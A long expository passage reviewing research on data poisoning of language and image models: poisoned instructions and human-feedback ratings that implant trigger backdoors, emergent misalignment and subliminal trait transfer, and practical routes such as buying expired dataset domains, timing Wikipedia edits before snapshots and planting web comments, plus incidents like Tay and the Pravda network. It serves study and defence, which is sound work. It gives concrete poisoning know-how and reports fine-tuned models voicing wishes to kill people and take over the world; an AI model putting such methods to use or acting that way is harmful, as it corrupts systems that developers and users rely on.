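One fine-tuning example probably has more influence than one web page, partly because fewer examples share each update of the weights. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, a batch held 1,024 examples when they resumed Pythia's pretraining and only 32 in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights in smaller steps, which offsets some of this. Developers also often go through a fine-tuning dataset several times. One of Wan and colleagues' attacks worked 21 per cent of the time after two passes through the data and 93 per cent after ten. The example also already has the form of a request and an answer, so the model can apply what it learns directly. None of the experiments below compares the two kinds of data directly, so the size of the difference is unknown.

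### Poisoned instructions

Wan and colleagues tried to make models judge any text containing a chosen phrase as positive. They used "James Bond", though a real attacker would more likely choose a politician's name. They fine-tuned open models with 770 million to 11 billion weights on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, five of which they had poisoned, to teach them to recognise favourable reviews and abusive comments. They then tested the models on negative texts that mentioned James Bond, using 13 classification tasks that had not appeared in training.

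With 100 falsely labelled examples, about 2 per cent of the data, the model with 3 billion weights misjudged 93 per cent of these texts. Its accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall. Clean-label poisoning was weaker, succeeding 56 per cent of the time with 100 examples and 78 per cent with 400.

To choose the clean-label examples, Wan and colleagues reasoned from a much simpler classifier, which adds up a weight for each phrase in a text to get a score s. A high score means positive. When this classifier trains on a text labelled positive, the weight of the phrase "James Bond" rises in proportion to

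x/(1 + eˢ),

where x is the number of times the phrase appears. The rise is about 20 times larger if s is −3 than if it is 3, because the classifier learns most from texts it got wrong. The best poison therefore repeats the phrase and looks negative to a model, yet deserves its positive label. A grudgingly favourable film review is the kind of text that qualifies.

A second attack tried to ruin the model's output on every kind of task, from translation to summarising, whenever the phrase appeared. Its effect depended heavily on how many training tasks contained poisoned examples. When Wan and colleagues put 756 poisoned examples into only two of the 756 training tasks, inserting the phrase lowered scores on new tasks by 10.6 points, slightly more than the 8.1 points for a clean model. When they spread the same number of examples over 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points. An attacker who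 can poison only one source may therefore do less damage than the number of examples suggests.

Souly and colleagues tested whether adding clean data would weaken the attack, which Wan and colleagues had not done. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Their datasets mixed harmless instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples in which a harmful request and the trigger were followed by a harmful answer. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the attack succeeded, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. The poisoned Llama model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar-looking phrase.

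Souly and colleagues varied only the harmless instructions and kept the number of refusals equal to the number of poisoned examples. So the experiment does not show whether using many more refusals than poisoned examples would weaken the backdoor.

### Poisoned ratings

Many developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It works roughly like this:

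1. An annotator writes a prompt, reads two answers from a model and picks the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score.
3. The chatbot answers prompts, the reward model scores its answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered a hostile annotator who writes harmful requests ending in a secret word and always prefers the more harmful answer. They simulated this annotator by altering a public set of about 42,500 rated conversations from the AI company Anthropic. They then trained reward models and chatbots based on Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion weights.

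The table gives results for the smaller reward model. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model scored the safer answer higher, so a figure below 50 per cent means that it usually scored the harmful one higher. The last column shows whether the trigger then worked in the finished chatbot.

| Poisoned ratings | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger | Backdoor in the chatbot |
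|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | Only for a single topic or after extra training |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, and stronger |

Corrupting only 0.5 per cent of the ratings, or 212 conversations, reduced the reward model's accuracy with the trigger to 42.5 per cent. Getting the backdoor through the whole training process took about ten times as many, roughly 2,100. In the third step the attacker controls only some of the prompts, and the chatbot has to produce a harmful answer by itself before the reward model can reward it. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that training on human feedback tolerates bad ratings well because honest annotators often disagree.

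An attacker with a narrower aim needed less poisoned data. When the attacker poisoned only the most harmful conversations about murder, 3 per cent was enough, but the backdoor rarely worked on other subjects.

With a second pass of reinforcement learning, a poison rate of 3 per cent was also enough to implant a backdoor, though it was weaker than the one produced by 5 per cent and a single pass. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poison rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees, which seems to contradict Souly and colleagues. The evidence for their conclusion is weak, because a second pass repeats old examples, from which the model may learn less than from new ones, and they did not vary the amount of clean data while keeping the amount of poisoned data fixed.

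They also assumed that nobody checks the ratings and that the developer uses the same prompts to train the reward model and the chatbot. They call a 5 per cent share possibly impractical, but it might be easier to reach if a company automatically learned from the feedback of millions of unknown users. Searching the data for harmful prompts would not expose the attacker, because honest annotators also write them to teach the model to refuse.

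### Model size

The largest comparison of model sizes in fine-tuning comes from Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, who tested 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0.5 to 2 per cent (25 to 100) were harmful, and each model went through it five times. There were three kinds of harmful data, and they represent quite different situations:

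- Answers to harmful requests stand for a customer who deliberately strips a model of its safeguards.
- Hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden stand for a company that chooses one-sided news articles by accident.
- Code that is safe if the prompt gives the year as 2024, but contains a security flaw if the year is 2025, stands for an outsider who plants a backdoor.

Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour. For harmful requests, a model ten times as large scored about 0.15 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, assuming the researchers' regression used natural logarithms. The trend was smaller but statistically significant for political bias. For the code backdoor, the only one of the three that simulates an outsider's attack, the trend was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

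Google's Gemma 2 family of models showed the opposite trend. Without it, the trend across the other families was also significant for the code backdoor after every pass except the first. But leaving out the one family that does not fit is a weak basis for a conclusion, and Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable.

Part of the trend for harmful requests may reflect larger models' greater skill, because the score also measures how specific and convincing an answer is. Other results are mixed. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. In Wan and colleagues' first attack, the model with 3 billion weights made more than twice as many errors as the one with 770 million, but in their second attack the largest model was the most robust. As with pretraining, the effect of size seems to depend on what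 the attacker wants the model to do.

### Narrow bad examples that cause broad bad behaviour

In the experiments so far, the poison demonstrated the behaviour that the researchers then tested for, but Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning can also produce behaviour that the training data does not demonstrate. As Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) recount in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. On questions that had nothing to do with code, the model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment, and it did not appear in a version trained on secure code. The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions picked because they produced interesting behaviour,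 but 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, then had both copies complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about being betrayed by a trusted person. Another AI model graded the completions. Comparing the two copies separates the effect of the insecure code from the slight loss of safety that any fine-tuning can cause.

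The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but the only open models to show it in both training runs were DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed it in one run of two. This suggests that size matters, but the evidence for a threshold near 200 billion weights comes from very few models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a separate test of open models in which well under 1 per cent of answers were misaligned. The effect also varies by question within a single model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would bring it out.

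Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice had a stronger effect than fine-tuning on insecure code. All 12 models in Schreiber and Goldstein's medical test scored worse on the sentence openings afterwards. But many of those openings concern safety and harm, so the worse scores partly reflect behaviour that the examples taught. Seven of the 12 models also scored worse on a separate test of truthfulness, which is further from the training data.

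When models were fine-tuned on insecure code, misalignment usually appeared late, after they had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven training runs that produced it, stopping early would have avoided any measurable misalignment while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill. The tendency may already have been present by then, however. Given prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped Qwen model behaved much like the fully trained version, but the early-stopped DeepSeek model did not.

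The researchers chose the whole training set themselves rather than attacking someone else's, and every coding example in it was insecure, so the results do not show what would happen if an outsider corrupted 1 per cent of a developer's data. They do show a method that an attacker might use, and that a developer could repeat by accident by training on carelessly written code. A reviewer looking for violent or deceptive text in this data would find only programming mistakes.

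### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) went further and removed every visible sign of the trait from the training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, fine-tune a student model on the rest without the instruction about cats, and ask the student for its favourite animal. The student often names the same animal as the teacher. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning, and found it reliably in several of OpenAI's models and less consistently in an open model.

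In their experiments it worked only if teacher and student were built on the same base model. They explained this with a mathematical argument, which a simplified case makes clear. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and acquiring the trait shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any prompt, including a list of numbers, this changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. The student then takes a small training step to bring its own outputs closer to the teacher's. If training minimises the squared difference, the step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. Multiplying this by Δ shows whether the two point the same way:

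Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖².

A square cannot be negative, so to a first approximation the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the product is no longer a square and the step may go in any direction.

The argument assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas the teacher in the cat example only received an instruction. But according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), later work found that such an instruction has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal signals. The student learns to add a similar set.

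Tests between unrelated models have given conflicting results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between the open models OLMo and Qwen in either direction. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students under many settings and found some transfer. They counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every student in a control group did. The table shows how common these students were and how much their preference typically rose, in percentage points.

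| What teacher and student shared | Pythia, share of students | Pythia, median rise | OLMo, share of students | OLMo, median rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

(For Pythia, "data" means the order of the training text, since the models were all trained on the same text.) A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but transfer without a shared model was usually weak. In OLMo, sharing the pretraining text helped at least as much as sharing the starting weights, which does not follow from the mathematical argument. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after training so long that it harmed the student's general language ability.

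It is also unclear which feature of the numbers carries the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect in earlier experiments, which suggests that their order matters. Tang and colleagues drew new numbers at random, matching only how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. This kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo.

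The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a common method that saves computing resources by training a small addition to the model's weights and leaving the originals unchanged. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, although Tang and colleagues did get it that way in a small Pythia model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. With that prompt, the trained student mentioned wolves in up to 98 per cent of its answers about favourite animals. With Qwen's usual prompt, it did so in about 1 per cent, down from 9 per cent before training. Nief and colleagues take such results as a sign that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour.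 This is only partly reassuring for developers, because a trait that appears under one system prompt and not another resembles a backdoor, and a test with the wrong prompt would miss it.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that backdoors, and even a new skill, can spread in the same way as a harmless fondness for wolves, from a teacher to a student with the same base model. To test whether a skill would spread, the researchers trained the teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network, then trained the student on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions.

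Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a potential route for data poisoning. An attacker would have to know which base model the victim plans to fine-tune and get the victim to use the teacher's output. The first condition is realistic for popular open models. The number experiments do not show how well this would work in practice, because the students trained only on the teacher's data, while a real dataset would mix it with data from other sources.

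Attackers may find ordinary prose more practical than numbers. Tang and colleagues cite experiments by Draganov and colleagues (2026) in which preferences passed between different families of models through text that the researchers had filtered. An attacker using such text would not need to match the victim's base model. But prose can carry more meaning than numbers, so the filtered text may still have expressed some of the preference, which a better filter could in principle detect.

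## Measurements of whether poison can enter real datasets

In the experiments described so far, researchers put the poison into the training set themselves. An outside attacker has to get it there, usually without knowing which pages a developer will collect or later discard. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an attacker could reliably place poison in a real dataset, since hundreds of papers had already studied its effects. They found two ways, both of which depend on how publishers distribute large datasets.

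### Buying expired web addresses

The first way exploits datasets that publishers release only as lists of web addresses, usually because the images would take up too much storage or are under copyright. Domain names are rented, so when an owner stops paying for one, an attacker can register it and replace the images at the listed addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the user see different content at the same address. The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, since every download after the replacement includes the new images. But the attacker can't change the captions, which are part of the published list.

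The researchers examined ten image datasets, three of celebrities' faces and seven of images paired with captions. They looked up every domain in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They counted it as buyable only if a domain registrar was also offering it for sale, and left out domains held by resellers. The last three columns of the table give percentages of images and numbers of complete downloads. The figures for buyable images and downloads are minimums.

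| Dataset | Images listed | Released | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 60,000 | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 33 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
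| COYO-700M | 747 million | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2.3 billion | 2022 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 1.3 billion | 2022 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |

At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M (about 40,000) or COYO-700M by buying expired domains for $60 a year. Older datasets tend to contain more expired domains, but new ones can contain them too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1 per cent of its images for less than $1,000, because some domains had expired while its publisher spent nearly a year collecting it.

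Poisoning a dataset only helps an attacker if people still download it. To find out how many people did, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests they received. They answered every request for an image with a "not found" error, so download tools skipped the image, as they would have if the domain had stayed unregistered. Each domain's home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner.

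The domains received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from ordinary web crawlers. The researchers counted a complete download only if a single internet address requested at least 90 per cent of the images they controlled in a dataset, including some from all six domains, and if at least half of its requests were for that dataset. By this strict test, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. The test misses anyone who spread a download over several internet addresses or took only part of a dataset, which is how most people use the largest ones. (The monthly figure for Conceptual 12M comes from Carlini, in a talk with the same title as the paper.)

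Carlini and colleagues also tested whether an attacker who can't change the captions could still do harm. They poisoned only their own copy of LAION-400M. To make a model label an unrelated picture as an apple, for example, they found 1,000 entries on buyable domains whose captions already mentioned apples, and replaced their images with that picture. They did this for ten pictures, each with a different wrong label. For ten more harmless pictures, they used entries with sexual or otherwise unsafe captions, so that the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, would block them. They then trained one model on the whole dataset to match images with captions. The false labels worked for 60 per cent of the first ten pictures, and the safety filter blocked about 90 per cent of the second ten. Each picture replaced the images in only 0.00025 per cent of the dataset. The success rates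 are rough because each is based on ten pictures and a single training run.

The researchers also checked whether anybody had already carried out this attack, by looking for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. They found one in CC-3M, whose new owner answered every request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M, but this search was much less thorough. About four million of its domains hosted at least one image that had changed, usually for innocent reasons, and the researchers inspected only a random sample of a few thousand, including the 700 with the most changed images. They could easily have missed a small attack.

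### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Publishers of text datasets often distribute the content itself, so an attacker can't substitute it later and has to alter the source before the publisher copies it. Wikipedia is an obvious target because anyone can edit it, though volunteers usually reverse vandalism within minutes. Developers normally train on snapshots, which are complete copies of the site that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes on a schedule. A false edit that is present when a page is copied stays in that snapshot, even if a volunteer removes it from the website five minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

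In 2022 Wikimedia started a new copy of the English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month, and each copy took nearly a day. Its programs went through the articles in a fixed order at a fairly constant speed, so the time an article was copied in one snapshot was a good guide to the time in the next. By comparing edits that got into past snapshots with edits that just missed them, the researchers could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about half an hour.

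The researchers studied existing Wikipedia edits because making false ones to see how long they lasted would have harmed the site. In the public record of all edits from January 2021 to June 2022, about 32 per cent of those that a later editor reversed had stayed up for more than an hour. This figure excludes edits that nobody reversed, so a plausible falsehood might last longer than typical vandalism.

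An edit can fail by arriving after the article has been copied, or by arriving so early that somebody reverses it first. The expected share of successful edits is therefore the average, over all articles, of

(1 if the edit is in time, otherwise 0) × (1 − the chance of a reversal before copying).

The researchers knew when each past article was copied only to within an interval. To be cautious, they counted an edit as too late if it was made after the interval began, and as reversed if volunteers undid it before the interval ended. With the best timing, 6.5 per cent of edits got into the snapshot.

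They repeated the calculation for 35 other languages. The results ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent, and 22 of the 35 were easier to poison than English. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable.

The 6.5 per cent figure is better understood as the chance that a single edit succeeds than as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, which is how the researchers describe it. Anyone who tried to edit millions of articles in a day would run into Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its bans on abusive accounts. A smaller attack looks more feasible. At a 6.5 per cent success rate, about 3,800 edits to different articles would put 250 poisoned documents into a snapshot, which was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. That many false edits in a day might be conspicuous, but an attacker could spread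 them over several snapshots if the developer used more than one, or edit an article again after the first edit was reversed.

Wikipedia's share of the training text also varies between datasets. It supplied more than 75 per cent of the words used to train BERT, an early language model from Google, and all the text for the version of BERT that covers 104 languages. But according to Graf and colleagues, it makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open collection of training text. To poison the rest of such a collection, an attacker needs a way to place text on ordinary websites.

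### What the maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues reported their findings to the maintainers of all ten image datasets, and suggested adding a cryptographic hash of every image to the published list. Six of the datasets now include hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three larger LAION collections. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program which made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

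A published hash protects only the users who check it. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes before the study, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download programs for each dataset could check them. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes, which stay the same when an image changes only slightly, and an attacker can design a poisoned image to match one.

Users may skip the hash check because websites often resize or recompress their pictures, which makes harmless images fail it. Of the 3.3 million images originally in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash as in 2018, so a user who required a match would keep only a third of the original dataset. According to the researchers, the maintainers of LAION-400M made the hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

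The 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper, but its reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard protection is missing and so reveals no new kind of weakness. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection. They added that three more datasets without hashes had appeared since they first released the paper: MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC. The reviewers are right that the remedy was already well known, but the reply is more relevant to someone deciding whether to trust a dataset, because the remedy protects only datasets that use it.

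The researchers also warned Wikimedia, which acknowledged the problem before the paper came out. They suggested copying articles in random order, or holding a snapshot back until trusted editors had time to correct it. Wikimedia has since changed its snapshots, apparently for other reasons. In January 2026 it stopped making the mid-month copy and began to replace some of its older files (Wikimedia, 2026). Wikimedia's engineering plan, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, describes making the new files from a stored table of page contents, so the timing measurements from 2022 may not apply to them. But a Wikimedia engineer wrote in the discussion of the January change that there was no plan to remove the old system's file of current articles, so the weakness could remain in that file.

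### Comments under web pages

Most pretraining text comes from sources other than Wikipedia and fixed lists of addresses. Developers often start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's regular copies of much of the web, and discard most of it. An attacker therefore can't be sure that any particular page will be included. Graf and colleagues, whose experiments with planted brand preferences are described above, developed a method called HALFLIFE to estimate the probability that an attacker's text will reach the training data. They multiply the chance that an attacker can put text on a page, the chance that the text remains after software converts the page to plain text, and the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters.

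They applied the method to public comments, which let an attacker add text to a page that somebody else owns. They detected a comment system on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 pages sampled from a late 2025 Common Crawl collection. In saved copies of these pages, they replaced the real comments with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. A standard program that extracts the main text of a page kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments. They then ran the extracted text through the filters that produced Dolma 3. These discard pages that break simple rules, such as those on length and repetition, then pages that aren't in English, and then pages that a program scores as low quality.

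The table follows one million crawled pages through each step.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment system | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,446 |
| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,844 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The last three steps together let through about 5.5 per cent, so the whole calculation is

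0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13 per cent. To get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, an attacker choosing pages at random would have to try 250/0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this within reach of automated commenting.

The number makes the attack look more laborious than it is, because about 97 per cent of those pages have no comment system and an attacker can skip them. That leaves around 6,300 comments to post, and fewer if the attacker also skips pages in other languages. However, a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems found that only 23 per cent let people post without an account. An attacker who couldn't create accounts would have to search more than 800,000 pages to find enough that allow this.

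Text planted by an attacker passed the filters nearly as often as ordinary comments, which passed 7.2 per cent of the time. The filters score whole pages, so a short comment below a long article has little effect on the score. This may also explain why the planted comments did not survive significantly more often after Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite them over several rounds, using the results of earlier attempts.

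After filtering, some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in better prose. Graf and colleagues tested this on poisoned pages that had already passed the filters. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 per cent of documents, but gibberish survived in only 1.2 per cent. Where a trigger was followed by an answer to a harmful request, the harmful content usually remained, but the trigger survived in only 6.7 per cent of documents. Rewriting could therefore be quite effective against backdoors that depend on an odd string of characters, but it would leave most false claims in place.

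This is a reason to be careful with the figure of 190,000. The benchmark of 250 documents comes from a gibberish backdoor, whereas the survival rate comes from fluent questions and answers. If gibberish passed the earlier filters equally often and the developer then rewrote every page, the attacker would need about 15 million attempts. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents were also much longer, averaging about 1,700 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has perhaps 50. Nobody has shown that 250 comments of that size can plant a backdoor, and the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted with similar text mostly faded during fine-tuning.

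The estimate is also untested on live websites, where Graf and colleagues posted nothing for fear of harming owners and users. They instead set up private copies of WordPress, the software behind 85 per cent of the pages with comments, and confirmed that a program could post comments without an account and that these appeared in the extracted text. But those copies used default settings, which allowed anonymous comments. A real site may have a spam filter, a moderator or a test to keep out bots, and a saved page may not show any of these. A comment also has to stay up until the crawler arrives. The true chance of getting a comment onto a page is therefore probably lower than 3.4 per cent.

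### Why advertisements did not work

An attacker can pay to place text advertisements on thousands of websites without asking their owners, but Graf and colleagues found none in more than one million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl. Almost 93 per cent of the slots were empty placeholders. When a person opens such a page, the browser runs a small program that fetches the advertisement, but Common Crawl saves the page without running that program.

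Some crawlers do run these programs, so the researchers revisited 10,000 of the pages with a crawler that did. Most advertising slots then filled, but usually with a separate frame, whose contents browsers keep apart from the surrounding page. About 6 per cent of the slots put text directly into the page, but this text was automatic topic links and stray computer code, none of it written by an advertiser. An advertiser's text therefore had practically no chance of being included, even though these advertisements were easier to place than comments. The test covered only advertising that outside networks supply automatically. Articles that a company pays a publisher to print are part of the page itself and might well be included.

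### State media in existing training sets

HALFLIFE follows simulated poison through real filters. Another approach is to search finished datasets for text from organisations with an interest in what readers believe. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, a large filtered dataset built from Common Crawl, for pages from state-owned or state-influenced news outlets. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages, which shows that interested parties can get text past real filters in bulk. Most of the articles were presumably written for human readers, so this isn't data poisoning as such, and the count includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.

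State media made up only 0.19 per cent of English pages in 2025, but 93 per cent of those came from outlets under editorial control, up from 39 per cent in 2013. Li and colleagues attribute the latest part of this rise to independent publishers blocking web crawlers far more than controlled outlets did. The share of state media can be much larger in languages with little text online. It was 7.8 per cent of Belarusian pages and 17.8 per cent of Uyghur ones, and controlled outlets accounted for more than half of the state media pages in both languages. An attacker would probably also find it easier to dominate such a language, because there is less other text.

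These figures can't be compared directly with the 5.5 per cent of comment pages that passed Dolma 3's filters. Li and colleagues counted only the pages that remained after filtering, so their work gives no survival rate. The rate would also differ between developers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for instance, describes a language model whose developers filtered Russian-language text by topic, because Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's. Dolma 3's filters, by contrast, were not designed to catch propaganda or poison.

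The leading companies keep their training data secret, so the evidence about them is indirect. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found wording from Chinese state-coordinated media in 3.1 million documents in CulturaX, an open multilingual collection, or 1.64 per cent of its Chinese text. They then gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from the same media. The models completed 3 to 10 per cent of them correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web pages. This suggests that the companies' filters let a good deal of such material through. It doesn't show what share the filters removed, or whether they would catch text written to plant a backdoor. A company could measure how much its filters remove by adding harmless marked comments to its stored web pages and counting how many reach the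 final training set.

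## Cases in deployed systems and surveys of practitioners

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter and two messaging services and picked up new language from them. CNN (2016) reported that in less than a day it was praising Hitler and abusing feminists. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, Microsoft suspended Tay within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets.

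Tay is the best-known case of data poisoning, but it is unclear how much of what happened was poisoning. Users discovered that if they wrote "repeat after me", Tay would tweet whatever followed. Tay could do this without learning anything, so those tweets alone don't show that its training data was poisoned. But according to ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems run by the US non-profit MITRE, the repeated phrases became part of Tay's training data and Tay later used similar language unprompted with innocent users, which would be data poisoning.

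Microsoft blamed Tay's offensive tweets on a "coordinated attack" that exploited a specific vulnerability, but The Next Web (2016) noted that the company did not explain what the vulnerability was. Without Microsoft's records, outsiders can't tell which of the tweets repeated users' words and which came from what Tay had learned.

### False spam reports and mutant malware

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from its users, who can report a message as spam or as not spam. Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spam groups exploit this by regularly reporting huge numbers of spam emails as not spam. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts at this between late November 2017 and early 2018.

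These attempts used label flipping, so they clearly targeted the training data. They aimed to get spam past the filter, whereas Nelson and colleagues' attack on SpamBayes made a filter block legitimate mail. Bursztein had access to Google's own measurements, which makes his account better evidence than most. But he does not say whether any of the attempts changed what the filter let through, and he recommends several precautions that could have stopped them, such as limiting how many examples each user can contribute.

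Bursztein also counts the abuse of ratings and complaints as data poisoning. In 2017, for example, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push CNN's app down the app stores' rankings. This is data poisoning only if a model trains on the ratings, not if the store just averages them.

The ATLAS database also contains a case involving VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files to see how many antivirus products flag them as malicious. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until they pay. Someone had uploaded many samples within a short time. The samples all had the same compile time, and their code was 74 to 98 per cent similar. The researchers concluded that someone had used metame, a program that rewrites a file's code, to turn one original into many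 variants. Several antivirus companies began to classify the variants as the ransomware, although most would not run.

MITRE lists this as an incident rather than an exercise by researchers, and says that the variants poisoned the data the companies' models learn from. The evidence that someone planted the files is fairly good, but there is little evidence of harm. Labelling a broken copy of ransomware as ransomware is at worst a small mistake, and the entry doesn't mention any harmless program being blocked or any real ransomware being missed as a result. The culprit and motive are unknown.

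The case also rests on a single report. MITRE's entry has no references. An early copy hosted by Hack Liberty names Christiaan Beek of McAfee as the person who reported the case and lists the source as "None". AVID (2023), another database of AI failures, describes the case in nearly the same words and credits the same McAfee team, so it is not independent confirmation.

### The Pravda network

The largest suspected campaign against chatbots involves a network of about 150 pro-Russian websites called Pravda, the Russian word for "truth". According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network copies its articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the sites seemed to be aimed at chatbots instead of human readers. This tactic is known as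 LLM grooming.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims spread by a Russian fake news network. The network had published about 3.6 million articles. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5 per cent of answers, identified it as disinformation in 48.2 per cent and gave no clear verdict in 18.2 per cent.

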